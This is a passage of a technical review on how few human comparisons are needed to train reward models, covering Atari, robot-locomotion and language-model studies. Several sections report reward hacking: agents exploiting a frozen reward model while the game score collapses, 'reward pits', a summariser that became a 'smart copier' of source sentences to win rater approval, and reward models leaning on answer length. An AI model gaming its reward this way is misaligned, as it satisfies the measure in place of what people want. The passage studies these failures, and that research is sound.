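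The rest came from raters who, trying to help, also rewarded behaviour that looked promising, despite the instruction to judge only outcomes. In Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring, and the agent learned that it could sometimes gain reward by letting the ball past and making an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game doesn't punish, and the agent became passive. Ibarz and colleagues also noticed that raters preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Those preferences created "reward pits", where the agent circled aimlessly.

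Part of the shortfall in Montezuma's Revenge comes from measuring the agent by the game's score when the raters had a different goal in mind. This doesn't explain the shortfall in Pong, where no rater wanted the agent to miss the ball. More feedback of the same kind would have reinforced the raters' preferences, whereas a demonstration can show the agent where to go without anyone having to reward the intermediate steps.

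### Freezing the reward model

A finished reward model should be usable for training any number of new agents without further human input. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model from the best run on each game and training a new agent on it from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the one that had trained alongside the changing reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, which is a clear sign of overoptimization. The learned rewards matched the true ones fairly well over long stretches of play but were imprecise from moment to moment, and the agent found ways to collect predicted reward from badly timed events.

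The same loopholes could appear during ordinary training, but the teacher's feedback closed them. When the agent began to exploit one, clips of the behaviour turned up among the pairs, the teacher marked them down, and the reward model changed. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. The 6,800 comparisons were thus enough to train one agent well in these three games, but anyone training a second would have needed to plan for more.

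### What a pretrained network added in 2018

The researchers also tried to help the reward model process images by building in layers from a network trained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. In other attempts, they used layers with random weights. They report that these changes at most slightly reduced the number of comparisons needed, and only in a few games. They then tried semi-supervised training, which uses the millions of unlabelled frames alongside the few thousand labelled pairs. It hardly reduced the number of comparisons needed, and it made training less stable.

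These are brief notes in an appendix, without numbers, so they are weak evidence. But they fit the conjecture by Leike and colleagues that prior learning helps if it supplies concepts the task requires, since knowing what a truck looks like does little to help judge whether a move in Qbert was good.

### When nobody can demonstrate, or not well enough

People can judge some tasks that they can't demonstrate. For example, probably no one could steer the simulated robot of 2017 through a backflip by hand.

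An agent trained only to imitate demonstrations can at best match them. With comparisons added, the agent outplayed the tester who recorded the demonstrations in Pong and Enduro, but continued training to imitate them still limited its performance in Enduro. When Ibarz and colleagues phased out the imitation during training, performance improved in Enduro but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

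Another way past the cap is to rank imperfect demonstrations and learn a reward from the ranking, so that the agent can extend the improvement from the worse demonstrations to the better ones. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) reports that agents trained this way on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, clearly outperformed every set of demonstrations they had learned from.

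A demonstrator can also be good at most of a task and careless about the rest. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee and keeps it away from the laptop, but takes little notice of how close it comes to people. A robot that trusts the demonstrations will infer that the distance to people matters little, and will need its first comparisons to correct that mistake. Their method keeps what the demonstrations imply about the laptop and treats the importance of the distance to people as unknown. In simulations with ten demonstrations, this raised performance by an average of 13% after five comparisons and 11% after ten, relative to a robot that fully trusted the demonstrations. So few comparisons can help because the reward is a weighted sum of a few given features, as in the work before 2017.

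Merker and colleagues also compared the effort involved. Twelve people who answered comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while twelve others who corrected the robot by moving its arm rated it at 31.7. Workload did not otherwise differ clearly between the groups.

### Buying demonstrations or comparisons

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) directly measured the trade-off between demonstrations and preferences in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*. They extended the automatic labels of 2018 so that demonstrations rank above everything the agent does throughout training. They first found an amount of each kind of feedback that gave moderate results by itself, then combined half of each amount. All the feedback was simulated, and the scores are averages over up to 16 runs.

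| Task | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 4,960 | 5,020 | 5,650 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 | 580 | 670 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 | −34 | −140 |
| Ant | 1,510 | 3,000 | 2,630 |

Comparisons alone never gave the best result. The differences between the other two columns are mostly within the noise, and the Cliff Walking results exclude two or three runs with demonstrations in which the agent kept falling off the cliff. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so the results show the trade-off when the demonstrator is excellent.

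Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, likewise found that simulated demonstrations sometimes matched or beat comparisons, with 10,000 segments of each. Neither experiment compares how many human hours the two types of feedback would take.

For language models, where a demonstration is a written answer, prices are easier to find. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, cite $0.50 to $1.00 for a person to write a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, so the number of examples roughly tracks their cost. They divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons in over 1,000 training runs. They trained the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the results apply to RLHF only by analogy.

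When the budget was below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. Above that, the best share of comparisons grew with the budget. On three of four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75%. Using no demonstrations hurt performance, most of all in mathematics, where the pretrained model tended to reply with a bare answer and comparisons alone didn't teach it to write out its steps in the required format. Using a tenth of the budget for demonstrations solved this. Similarly, in Montezuma's Revenge, comparisons did little until something else had brought the agent's policy near the right kind of behaviour.

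The exact split may matter less than these figures suggest. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with budgets of up to 15,000 examples. On most tasks, the splits that came within 10% of the best result spanned 55% to 75% of the possible range. Both findings can hold because returns diminish. Once a model has several thousand examples, improving its performance by a few percent can take several times as much data. A good split is still worth finding when those last few percent matter, and Wang and colleagues found that splits that work on a small model usually work on a larger one too.

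## Exploring first and reusing experience

Demonstrations give raters something worth comparing from the start, but they require someone who can perform the task. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) improves the first comparisons without demonstrations by letting the agent explore on its own before anyone judges it. Each time the reward model changes, the method rescores all the agent's past experience so that the agent can keep learning from it.

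A robot that sends random signals to its joints mostly twitches in place. A rater comparing two clips of twitching often has no preference, so a forced choice is close to a guess. Even a correct answer teaches the reward model little about walking, because neither clip shows anything like it. In the 2017 robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used such clips.

### A reward for reaching new states

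For the first 10,000 steps, a PEBBLE agent trains on a reward that has nothing to do with the task. The robot's state is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and the software stores every state the agent visits. The reward for a state s is

r = log ‖s − sₖ‖,

where sₖ is the k-th nearest state in storage and the bars denote distance. A posture close to many earlier ones earns little, and an unfamiliar one earns more. At a distance of 0.1 the reward is −2.3, at 1 it is 0, and at 10 it is 2.3.

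This formula comes from an estimate of entropy, which measures how evenly the agent's visits spread over the possible states. Entropy is the average of −log p(s), where p(s) is the density of visits around s. The agent has no direct way to know p(s), but the distances provide an estimate. Suppose the software has stored N states, each described by q numbers, and the k-th nearest neighbour of s lies at distance d. A ball of radius d around s then contains about k of the N states. Its volume is V·d^q, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so

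p(s) ≈ k / (N·V·d^q), and −log p(s) ≈ q log d + log(N·V / k).

For a given N, only d depends on where the agent goes, so raising the average of log d raises the entropy.

In this phase the agent learns to move in varied and coherent ways, though it learns nothing about the task, so the first clips a rater sees differ meaningfully. The phase takes no human time. In the locomotion experiments it lasted half as long as the interval between two rounds of comparisons.

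### Rescoring old experience

After exploring, the agent repeats a cycle. For two of the locomotion tasks, with a budget of 1,400 comparisons, it worked like this:

1. The software picked 140 pairs of 50-step clips from the stored experience, favouring pairs on which the reward model was least sure, and the teacher compared them.
2. Three small reward models trained on all the comparisons so far, with the same loss as in 2017.
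3. The software used the updated models to rescore every step in storage.
4. The policy trained on old and new steps while the agent took another 20,000 steps, and then the next round of comparisons began.

The policy-gradient algorithms of 2017 discard each batch of experience after using it. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores experience and trains on it repeatedly, so it needs much less experience to learn a task.

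A stored step keeps the score it had when the agent took it, which is a problem once the reward model changes. Suppose an early reward model gave 0.6 to a lunge that ends in a fall, and later comparisons bring this down to −0.4. Without rescoring, the third step of the cycle, the policy would go on training on the 0.6. Rescoring applies each new comparison to the agent's whole history and takes only computation.

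### What PEBBLE achieved with its budgets

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three tasks in which a simulated body has to walk or run. With 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, a newer policy-gradient algorithm, but with up to 2,100 comparisons it did not match PPO trained on the true reward. Each method was compared with its own algorithm trained on the true reward, so the result doesn't simply reflect SAC being a better algorithm than PPO.

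Robot-arm tasks took far more feedback. Budgets ranged from 2,500 comparisons for the easier tasks, such as closing a drawer, to 50,000 for the hardest. At four seconds per answer, a person would need almost three hours for the smallest budget and about 56 for the largest.

Lee and colleagues added rescoring and exploration one at a time on the four-legged walking task, with 1,400 comparisons. Rescoring improved performance significantly, and exploration then made learning faster and the final result better. They show this only as curves, so it is hard to quantify how much each contributed, but two other experiments also suggest that both help. In one, adding exploration to the rebuilt 2017 method, which does not reuse stored experience, improved performance on two of the three locomotion tasks.

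Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) ran the second experiment in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons. They had both methods explore first and choose pairs in the same way, and PEBBLE still did better in most cases, especially with the robot arm. That advantage must come mainly from SAC and the reuse of experience.

Exploration seems to matter less for robot arms. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) found that it didn't greatly improve results for them. Their explanation is that a walking robot can quickly try out much of what its body can do, whereas an arm has to reach a particular object and then handle it. A reward for visiting unfamiliar states doesn't favour the few in which the hand is on the object, such as a door handle.

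### The 50-comparison backflip

Lee and colleagues also taught some behaviours with their own feedback, comparing one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour. A one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, and a four-legged one learned to wave a front leg from 200. An agent trained on the benchmark's own reward for walking had reached the maximum score while using only one leg. With 200 comparisons, the researchers got it to walk on both.

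The 2017 backflip took 900 comparisons, eighteen times the new figure, but this doesn't establish an eighteenfold saving. Neither backflip has a score to compare, and 900 is the number the earlier researchers happened to use, not the smallest number that would have worked. The learning algorithm had also changed, and Lee and colleagues didn't try to teach a backflip with the rebuilt 2017 method. The locomotion experiments are better evidence of a saving, and the difference in budgets was much smaller in those.

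### Letting the reward model label its own data

An agent's storage contains millions of possible pairs of clips that nobody has compared. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) used some of them as extra training data for PEBBLE's reward model. The reward model predicts which clip in a pair the teacher would prefer. If it gives that clip a high enough probability of being preferred, SURF uses the prediction as a "pseudo-label" in place of the teacher's answer. The threshold was 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. In the Bradley–Terry model, these probabilities correspond to a gap of at least 4.6 or 6.9 between the two clips' scores.

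A pseudo-label can't add information about what the teacher wants, since it comes from the answers the model already has. It also changes the model very little on the clips that produced it, because the slope of the loss is at most 0.01 there. Park and colleagues say pseudo-labels help by pushing the reward model towards confident predictions on clips nobody has judged. This helps when those predictions are right.

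SURF also cuts a shorter piece out of each clip and keeps the original answer. The two pieces can start at different points, but they have the same random length because a clip's score is a sum over its steps. One comparison thus becomes many training examples. This assumes that a person would give the same answer after a slight shift or trim, which is reasonable for a steady walk but riskier if the cut removes the one moment that decided the answer.

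The software trims the pairs with pseudo-labels too. It takes the label from the full clips and trains the reward model on the trimmed ones, so the model learns to be consistent. On a walking task with 100 comparisons from a scripted teacher, pseudo-labels and trimming each improved on PEBBLE, and the two together worked best. The gains were largest with the fewest comparisons, 50 and 100.

On Window Open, a robot-arm task, SURF with 400 comparisons matched SAC trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE with the same number reached a success rate of only about 50%. Park and colleagues say PEBBLE needed 2,500 comparisons in the original experiments, about six times as many. But 2,500 was the smallest budget the PEBBLE researchers listed for any robot-arm task, so PEBBLE needs more than 400 and no more than 2,500, and the saving could be well below sixfold. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language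 Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), which has a vision-language model supply some of the labels, describes SURF's gains over PEBBLE at reduced budgets as moderate.

Ibarz and colleagues had found that semi-supervised training helped little on Atari. Atari's image input probably doesn't fully explain this, since SURF also improved on PEBBLE when the agent saw only camera images. With 200 comparisons, SURF performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in one walking task.

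### Reward models trained on other tasks

PEBBLE and SURF start each task with an untrained reward model. Hejna and Sadigh instead trained one on ten robot-arm tasks and then adapted it to a new one. They used a method called MAML, which looks for starting weights that a few training steps can turn into a good model for any of the tasks. If ψ stands for the weights, Lᵢ for the loss on the comparisons from task i, and α for the size of a training step, it minimises

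Σᵢ Lᵢ(ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ)).

The expression in brackets gives the weights after one step of training on task i, so the sum measures how good the model is after adapting. On a new task, the software resets the model to these starting weights after every round of comparisons and adapts it again to all the answers collected so far. Hejna and Sadigh got worse results when they let training continue from the previous round instead.

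The method got a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budgets, such as 2,500 comparisons instead of 50,000. With a scripted teacher, it reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of six new tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the reduced budgets. Cutting the feedback by another half made little difference on three of the tasks.

The twentyfold saving leaves out the feedback on the ten earlier tasks. Each had 25 variations, with the objects in different positions, and each variation came with 6,000 comparisons, for a total of 1.5 million. At four seconds each, people would have needed almost 1,700 hours to answer them. Reusing that feedback saves 47,500 comparisons on a new task that would otherwise need 50,000, so it would take 32 such tasks to save more comparisons than the earlier tasks used. It would take 158 tasks if each would otherwise need 10,000.

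Software, not people, answered these 1.5 million questions, using known reward functions. The human work was writing reward functions for ten tasks and programs that could perform them, which the benchmark's designers had already done. Where no reward function exists, Hejna and Sadigh suggest using policies trained for several tasks. The software can then assume, for example, that the policy trained to open windows does so better than the others. The method therefore suits a laboratory or company that already has many working skills on the same robot.

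The earlier tasks also have to resemble the new one. All ten involved the same arm handling objects on a table, which may explain why this pretraining helped so much more than the photographs of animals and vehicles did in the 2018 experiments. Hejna and Sadigh expect that starting from scratch would be better for a very different task.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, compare learning a new task from a few answers to a guessing game in which some of the answers are lies. Their agent first learns a family of tasks. For a new task, the software draws candidates from that family and predicts how a teacher would answer each comparison question if a given candidate were the right one. After the last answer, it chooses the candidate with the fewest wrong predictions. If every answer were correct and ruled out half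 of the remaining candidates, ten answers could pick out one candidate from about a thousand. The agent needs few comparisons because they only have to identify a task it already knows how to do.

A rough guess at the reward can also replace some comparisons. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) adds a learned correction to a simple formula, such as the distance from the robot's hand to the object. When the researchers cut the feedback on a robot-arm task from 50 comparisons per round to five, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the version with a hand-written formula stayed at 85% or more. The comparisons could even correct a formula with the wrong sign.

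### Teachers who make mistakes

Nearly all these results come from scripted teachers that never make a mistake. Such a teacher can correctly rank two clips that differ by a tiny fraction of a reward point, which no person could do by eye. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tried more human-like teachers, each with one weakness:

- one chose at random with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model, so it often got close pairs wrong;
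- one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, on easy and hard pairs alike;
- one gave more weight to the end of a clip, so that a step ten places before the end counted about a third as much as the last;
- one skipped pairs in which neither clip was any good;
- one called similar clips a tie.

Both PEBBLE and the rebuilt 2017 method often performed poorly with the two teachers that gave wrong answers, even though the first teacher's errors follow exactly the formula that the reward model assumes. Softening the labels to allow for a 10% chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, helped only slightly. Skips and ties did not cause the same harm. On the four-legged walking task, they were even more useful than a perfect choice for every pair, so forcing raters to choose may be a mistake.

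Cao and colleagues report that, on a task in which the arm presses a button, a later method called Meta-Reward-Net succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of the answers were wrong, and only 2% of the time when 15% were wrong. Adding the hand-written formula raised these success rates to 99% and 46%. But in most of the 2018 Atari games, error rates of up to 10% had hardly mattered, so the harm from wrong answers depends a good deal on the task and the method.

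The harm from wrong labels also depends on which pairs the teacher gets wrong. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated teachers whose mistakes fall on particular kinds of clips. Mistakes on pairs of similar clips often did less harm than random mistakes, since similar clips tend to deserve similar rewards. Mistakes did more harm when the clips were similar and the reward model was also unsure about them. At an error rate of 10%, these mistakes led to worse results than random ones on all three locomotion tasks, even with a method designed to detect and correct wrong labels.

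People are likely to make this harmful kind of mistake. When Hejna and Sadigh tested their method with a human rater, the pairs with the most disagreement among the reward models often looked identical, so they had to add more random pairs and let the rater skip some. A scripted teacher judges such pairs perfectly, so experiments with one make choosing pairs by disagreement look better than it would be with people.

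SURF can also multiply a teacher's mistakes, because its pseudo-labels extend a few answers to much more data. Li and colleagues suggest this may be why SURF often did worst of the four methods they compared on a running task with faulty teachers.

### Tests with people

Hejna and Sadigh had one expert train agents on four tasks. PEBBLE failed completely at closing a window, while the pretrained reward model made clear progress. On the robot-arm tasks, the expert also skipped fewer questions and answered more accurately with the pretrained model, probably because the arm was already moving towards objects and the clips were easier to tell apart. Exploration in PEBBLE is meant to provide the same benefit. In a simpler task, four people who knew the field gave 48 answers for each method, and the pretrained model did better for all four. It performed well unless a person's answers agreed with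 the true reward less than 75% of the time.

Cao and colleagues had five volunteers give 400 comparisons on Window Open. PEBBLE did poorly, and the version with a hand-written formula learned faster and succeeded more often. In the SURF experiments, PEBBLE also did badly on this task with 400 perfect answers, so its poor result here doesn't show that human answers are worse than scripted ones. The volunteers saw the true total reward above each clip. They didn't have to follow it, but it gave them help they would lack on a task without a reward function.

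In *LEMUR* (2026), two of the researchers each gave 200 comparisons in under half an hour. One preferred fast running and the other calm movement, and the simulated robot learned a visibly different gait for each. The researchers present this as a sign that the method can work with human feedback, but say it doesn't measure how non-experts would behave.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of human and scripted answers. Over seven sets of recorded behaviour, agents averaged 78.6 with scripted answers and 75.5 with human ones. Four people with no background in robotics judged the robot-arm tasks, where the scores differed by less than two points. The largest drop was on a walking task, from 108 to 91. These results are more encouraging than those with simulated mistakes, but the method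 learns from a fixed set of recordings, so the results don't show how well exploration and rescoring work with ordinary raters.

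## Starting the reward model from a pretrained language model

The reward models in the Atari experiments and most of those for robots started with random weights. A reward model for text can start from a pretrained language model instead. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI built one this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

### From predicting words to giving a score

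Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes 1,280 numbers that summarise the text so far, and an output layer turns these into a probability for each of 50,257 possible next tokens. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the output layer with one that computes the reward as a single weighted sum of the 1,280 numbers. The weights in the sum start out random, while the layers below start with their pretrained weights. Training on human labels then adjusts all the weights.

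Raters saw an opening text with four continuations and picked the best one, so that reading the opening once served for four options. If the scores are r₀ to r₃ and the rater picks option b, the loss is

loss = −ln [exp(r_b) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃))].

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. A choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two, so these label counts are not quite comparable with the Atari ones.

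The Atari network had to learn from its 5,500 comparisons both what a ship or a ball looks like and which events were good. To predict the next word well, a language model must already keep track of things like whether a passage is cheerful or whether a reply addresses the question. The reward model only has to learn from the labels which combination of these existing features matches what raters prefer. If exactly one of the 1,280 numbers tracked cheerfulness and each label ruled out half of the remaining candidates, eleven labels would be enough to find it. Real features are spread over many numbers and raters disagree, so in practice it takes thousands of labels.

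*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) scores answers about images with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a pretrained vision-language model's features. The researchers trained the probe without human preference labels, but they used a labelled benchmark to choose which layer to take the features from.

Pretraining also saved labels in another way. Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy, which started as GPT-2 too, on

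R = r − β ln(π / ρ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the policy gives to its continuation, ρ is the probability that the original language model gives to it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Text that the original model finds very unlikely costs the policy reward. The raters could therefore concentrate on style and leave coherence to the penalty. Without it, a policy trained on the score of a sentiment classifier produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

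### What 5,000 labels could teach

In the style tasks, the policy added 24 tokens to an excerpt from a book. Raters chose the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. Raters preferred the policy trained with 5,000 labels to the original model on 88% of excerpts for happiness and 86% for description.

Policies trained on 20,000 labels beat those trained on 5,000 only 52% and 53% of the time on the two tasks. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that 2,500 labels were enough for happiness and 5,000 for description. They suggest a link to an earlier finding that language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples, as one would expect if the pretrained model already represents sentiment. Collecting all the labels before training also worked as well as collecting them throughout, whereas in Pong, collecting them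 all beforehand had ruined the agent.

A stricter test, which used a smaller version of GPT-2 and a sentiment classifier in place of the raters, required more labels. It took 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's answers to do nearly as well as training directly on its score. But people preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human labels to one trained on the classifier in 77% of cases, so the human labels contained information about happy prose that a classifier built from product reviews lacked.

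These counts leave out some human work. The labelling company also asked raters test questions and threw away the answers of those who did badly. Ziegler and colleagues say that in a short training run, this screening can easily take more effort than the labels.

### Summaries that copied

For summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, the researchers collected up to 60,000 labels per task. This time they collected them throughout training. The results were strange:

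| Policy trained on 60,000 labels | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the original model | 96% | 91% |
| Preferred to a summary written by a person | 96% | 84% |
| Preferred to the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Share of sentences copied whole | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 | 29 |

The policy had become what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier", lifting whole sentences from the source and skipping greetings and other preambles. Raters had instructions to mark down inaccuracy but none against copying. The original model was accurate in only six of 30 summaries on each task, and copying is an easy way to be accurate, so training reinforced copying.

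That doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters checked whether the text was copied, a fast way to confirm that a summary is true. Raters from the same company judged the final results, so the 96% mostly shows that the policy had learned what these raters rewarded.

More labels would probably not have solved this. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. The task was also hard to judge consistently. When two researchers picked the best of four summaries, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time (chance would be 25%) and with the raters less than half the time. Ziegler and colleagues blame the quality of the labels, which was hard to check when training could not continue without them. They planned to collect labels in batches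 from then on.

### An extra stage on public votes

People had already left millions of judgments on public websites, and Leike and colleagues had proposed in 2018 to use existing data of this kind. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, did so at the AI company Anthropic. They inserted a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and the final comparisons. It used 8.3 million pairs:

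- 5.8 million came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where the better answer was the one with more votes or the one that the questioner had accepted;
- 1.1 million came from Reddit, where the better comment had more votes;
- 1.4 million came from Wikipedia, where an editor had undone suspected vandalism and the restored text was the better version.

Askell and colleagues tested the resulting model on summaries ranked by people, a test of common sense and five sets of ethical questions. With 500 comparisons from the new task, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy in networks with more than about a billion weights, but smaller ones didn't seem to benefit. With 5,000 comparisons the gain was smaller. They report that final accuracy often improved too, so some of the gain could remain with more data, but their curves show the advantage mainly below about 10,000 comparisons.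 They measured how often the model picked the better text and did not train a policy on its scores.

The form of the public data mattered too. When voters had ranked answer A above answer B, Askell and colleagues got better results by splitting the ranking into two exercises than by training on it directly. The model learned to prefer the label "good" to "bad" on A and "bad" to "good" on B. This added about 5 percentage points of accuracy after 500 comparisons and 2 after 5,000. The researchers suggest that a detailed ranking from one website may contradict the ranking the new task requires, in which case the model has to unlearn it. Their experiment with made-up symbols fits this explanation. The more they scrambled the ranking between the two stages, the more comparisons the model needed, and with enough scrambling the extra stage made results worse overall.

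### Fifteen million votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, extended the method to 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers ranked by votes, and to models with up to 72 billion parameters. Surprisingly, in a trial with 800,000 pairs per source, a model trained only on the mathematics board predicted people's preferences between chatbot answers about as well as one trained on all of Stack Exchange.

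They then fine-tuned the largest network on three preference datasets, with and without the forum stage. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly, after a correction for length and formatting:

| Test | 7,000 pairs, without / with | 100,000 pairs, without / with | 800,000 pairs, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices between chatbot answers | 64.8 / 66.7 | 65.1 / 66.9 | 68.1 / 68.9 |
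| Correct code | 60.8 / 69.3 | 67.3 / 70.2 | 72.2 / 73.5 |
| Correct mathematics | 69.9 / 77.2 | 72.8 / 78.2 | 79.4 / 83.0 |

On all three tests, training on 7,000 pairs with the forum stage gave better results than 100,000 pairs without it, but worse results than 800,000 without it. The three datasets differ in quality as well as size, so this comparison only roughly indicates how much data the forum stage can replace. The gain shrinks as the dataset grows, as it did for Askell and colleagues, but some remains at 800,000 pairs. For judgments about safety, the forum stage did not consistently improve the largest network.

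The method reduces the number of comparisons someone has to pay for but greatly increases the total number of human judgments. *WildReward* (2026) uses another free source of feedback, users' reactions in real conversations with chatbots. Its reward models, with 4 or 8 billion weights, did as well as or better than conventional ones trained on annotated pairs.

### Learning to tell language models apart

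Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, removed human judgments from the intermediate stage. Their method, POLAR, shows the reward model a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer. During pretraining, the reward model learns to score the candidate higher when it comes from the same language model as the reference than when it comes from a different one. The text came from 184 language models and training checkpoints. Training the larger of two reward models, which has 7 billion weights, took 3.6 trillion tokens of this text and 175 hours on 912 graphics processors.

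This teaches the network to detect differences between answers, but not which differences people care about. To teach it that, Dou and colleagues had company staff rank three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer served as the reference, and the model learned to score the second above the third. Even at one minute per prompt, the ranking would take 2,500 hours.

They tested how much these labels improved the smaller model, which has 1.8 billion weights. It picked the answer people preferred 66.3% of the time after pretraining alone and 74.0% after training on the rankings. Guessing would give 50%. The test gave the model the best answer as a reference, and after pretraining alone, POLAR barely beat a standard measure of text similarity, which scored 65.5% by picking the candidate closer to that reference.

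The benefit of pretraining was clearer when the researchers trained a chatbot on the reward models' scores. The chatbot averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before this training. The table shows its average after training with different reward models, all of which used the same human rankings.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
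| Rankings and reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Rankings, reference answers and POLAR pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

POLAR pretraining therefore accounts for about half of the smaller model's total gain and a third of the larger one's. Training the chatbot also required 1.25 million reference answers, which Dou and colleagues got from other companies' language models rather than from people.

Dou and colleagues contrast their 150,000 labelled examples with about 15 million for WorldPM and 40 million for a rival model, Skywork-Reward. This comparison overstates how much labelling their method saves. Most of WorldPM's labels are forum votes, and elsewhere in the paper Dou and colleagues describe the Skywork model as trained on 80,000 pairs, fewer than their own. They also didn't vary the number of labelled examples, so their experiments show that pretraining makes 150,000 examples more useful,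 but not how many fewer would be enough.

### Does the network already have the concept?

Leike and colleagues conjectured in 2018 that a capable system may already have the concepts needed to express what people want. The strongest evidence for this comes from reward models trained without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Leike, argue in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) that pretrained models already represent truthfulness, helpfulness and mathematical correctness, so training only has to bring these out.

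Their algorithm lets a pretrained model label its own data. Each example is a statement such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", which the model has to mark true or false. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds and revises labels one at a time in search of a set with a high value of

U = α·Σ ln P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions.

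The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which happens when all the labels follow a single concept that the model has learned. The second term penalises sets of labels that contradict each other, for example by rating A above B and B above A. Without that term, the search for helpfulness and harmlessness labels almost always gave every example the same label.

Training on these labels gave 68.0% accuracy at choosing the more helpful and harmless answer, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels. Each human training label came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four, so some of the difference comes from individual raters' quirks. On arithmetic problems and common misconceptions, the method's accuracy came within about a point of that from training on the correct answers.

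Wen and colleagues also labelled 5,000 pairs this way with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet and trained a reward model on them. An assistant trained against it matched, on average, one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model judged the assistants, so the comparison would miss any bias the two reward models shared. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) used the same algorithm for moral judgments and reports 71% to 75% accuracy, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels.

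Wen and colleagues tested the algorithm's limits with pairs of poems in which the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than chance. The model can recognize the word "sun", but it doesn't rate poems higher for mentioning it, so the preference could only have come from a person. A handful of labels might have been enough, since the feature is so simple. Wen and colleagues also expect people to keep writing the principles and checking that the model interprets them as intended.

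These results support the conjecture for widely shared concepts that people often write about. They don't show that the model will pick the right concept when several fit. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested related methods on data with a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth. Every method did worse, and combining several models only partly helped. The researchers suspect that earlier results were overoptimistic because the tests used idealised data.

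### Length as a shortcut

Human labels don't remove this ambiguity by themselves. Suppose the preferred answer is the longer one in 70 of 100 comparisons. Those 70 fit the rule "choose the longer answer" as well as the rule "choose the better answer", and the two rules differ only on the other 30. A pretrained network has features for both length and quality, and length is easier to use.

In the WorldPM experiments, very early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. Its predictions followed length more closely than the votes did, so it was exaggerating a real tendency in the data. With more training, accuracy on the longer-preferred pairs stayed about the same, while accuracy on the others rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so each further gain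 of the same size took several times as much data. Getting that much data is feasible when votes are free, but much harder with a few thousand paid comparisons.

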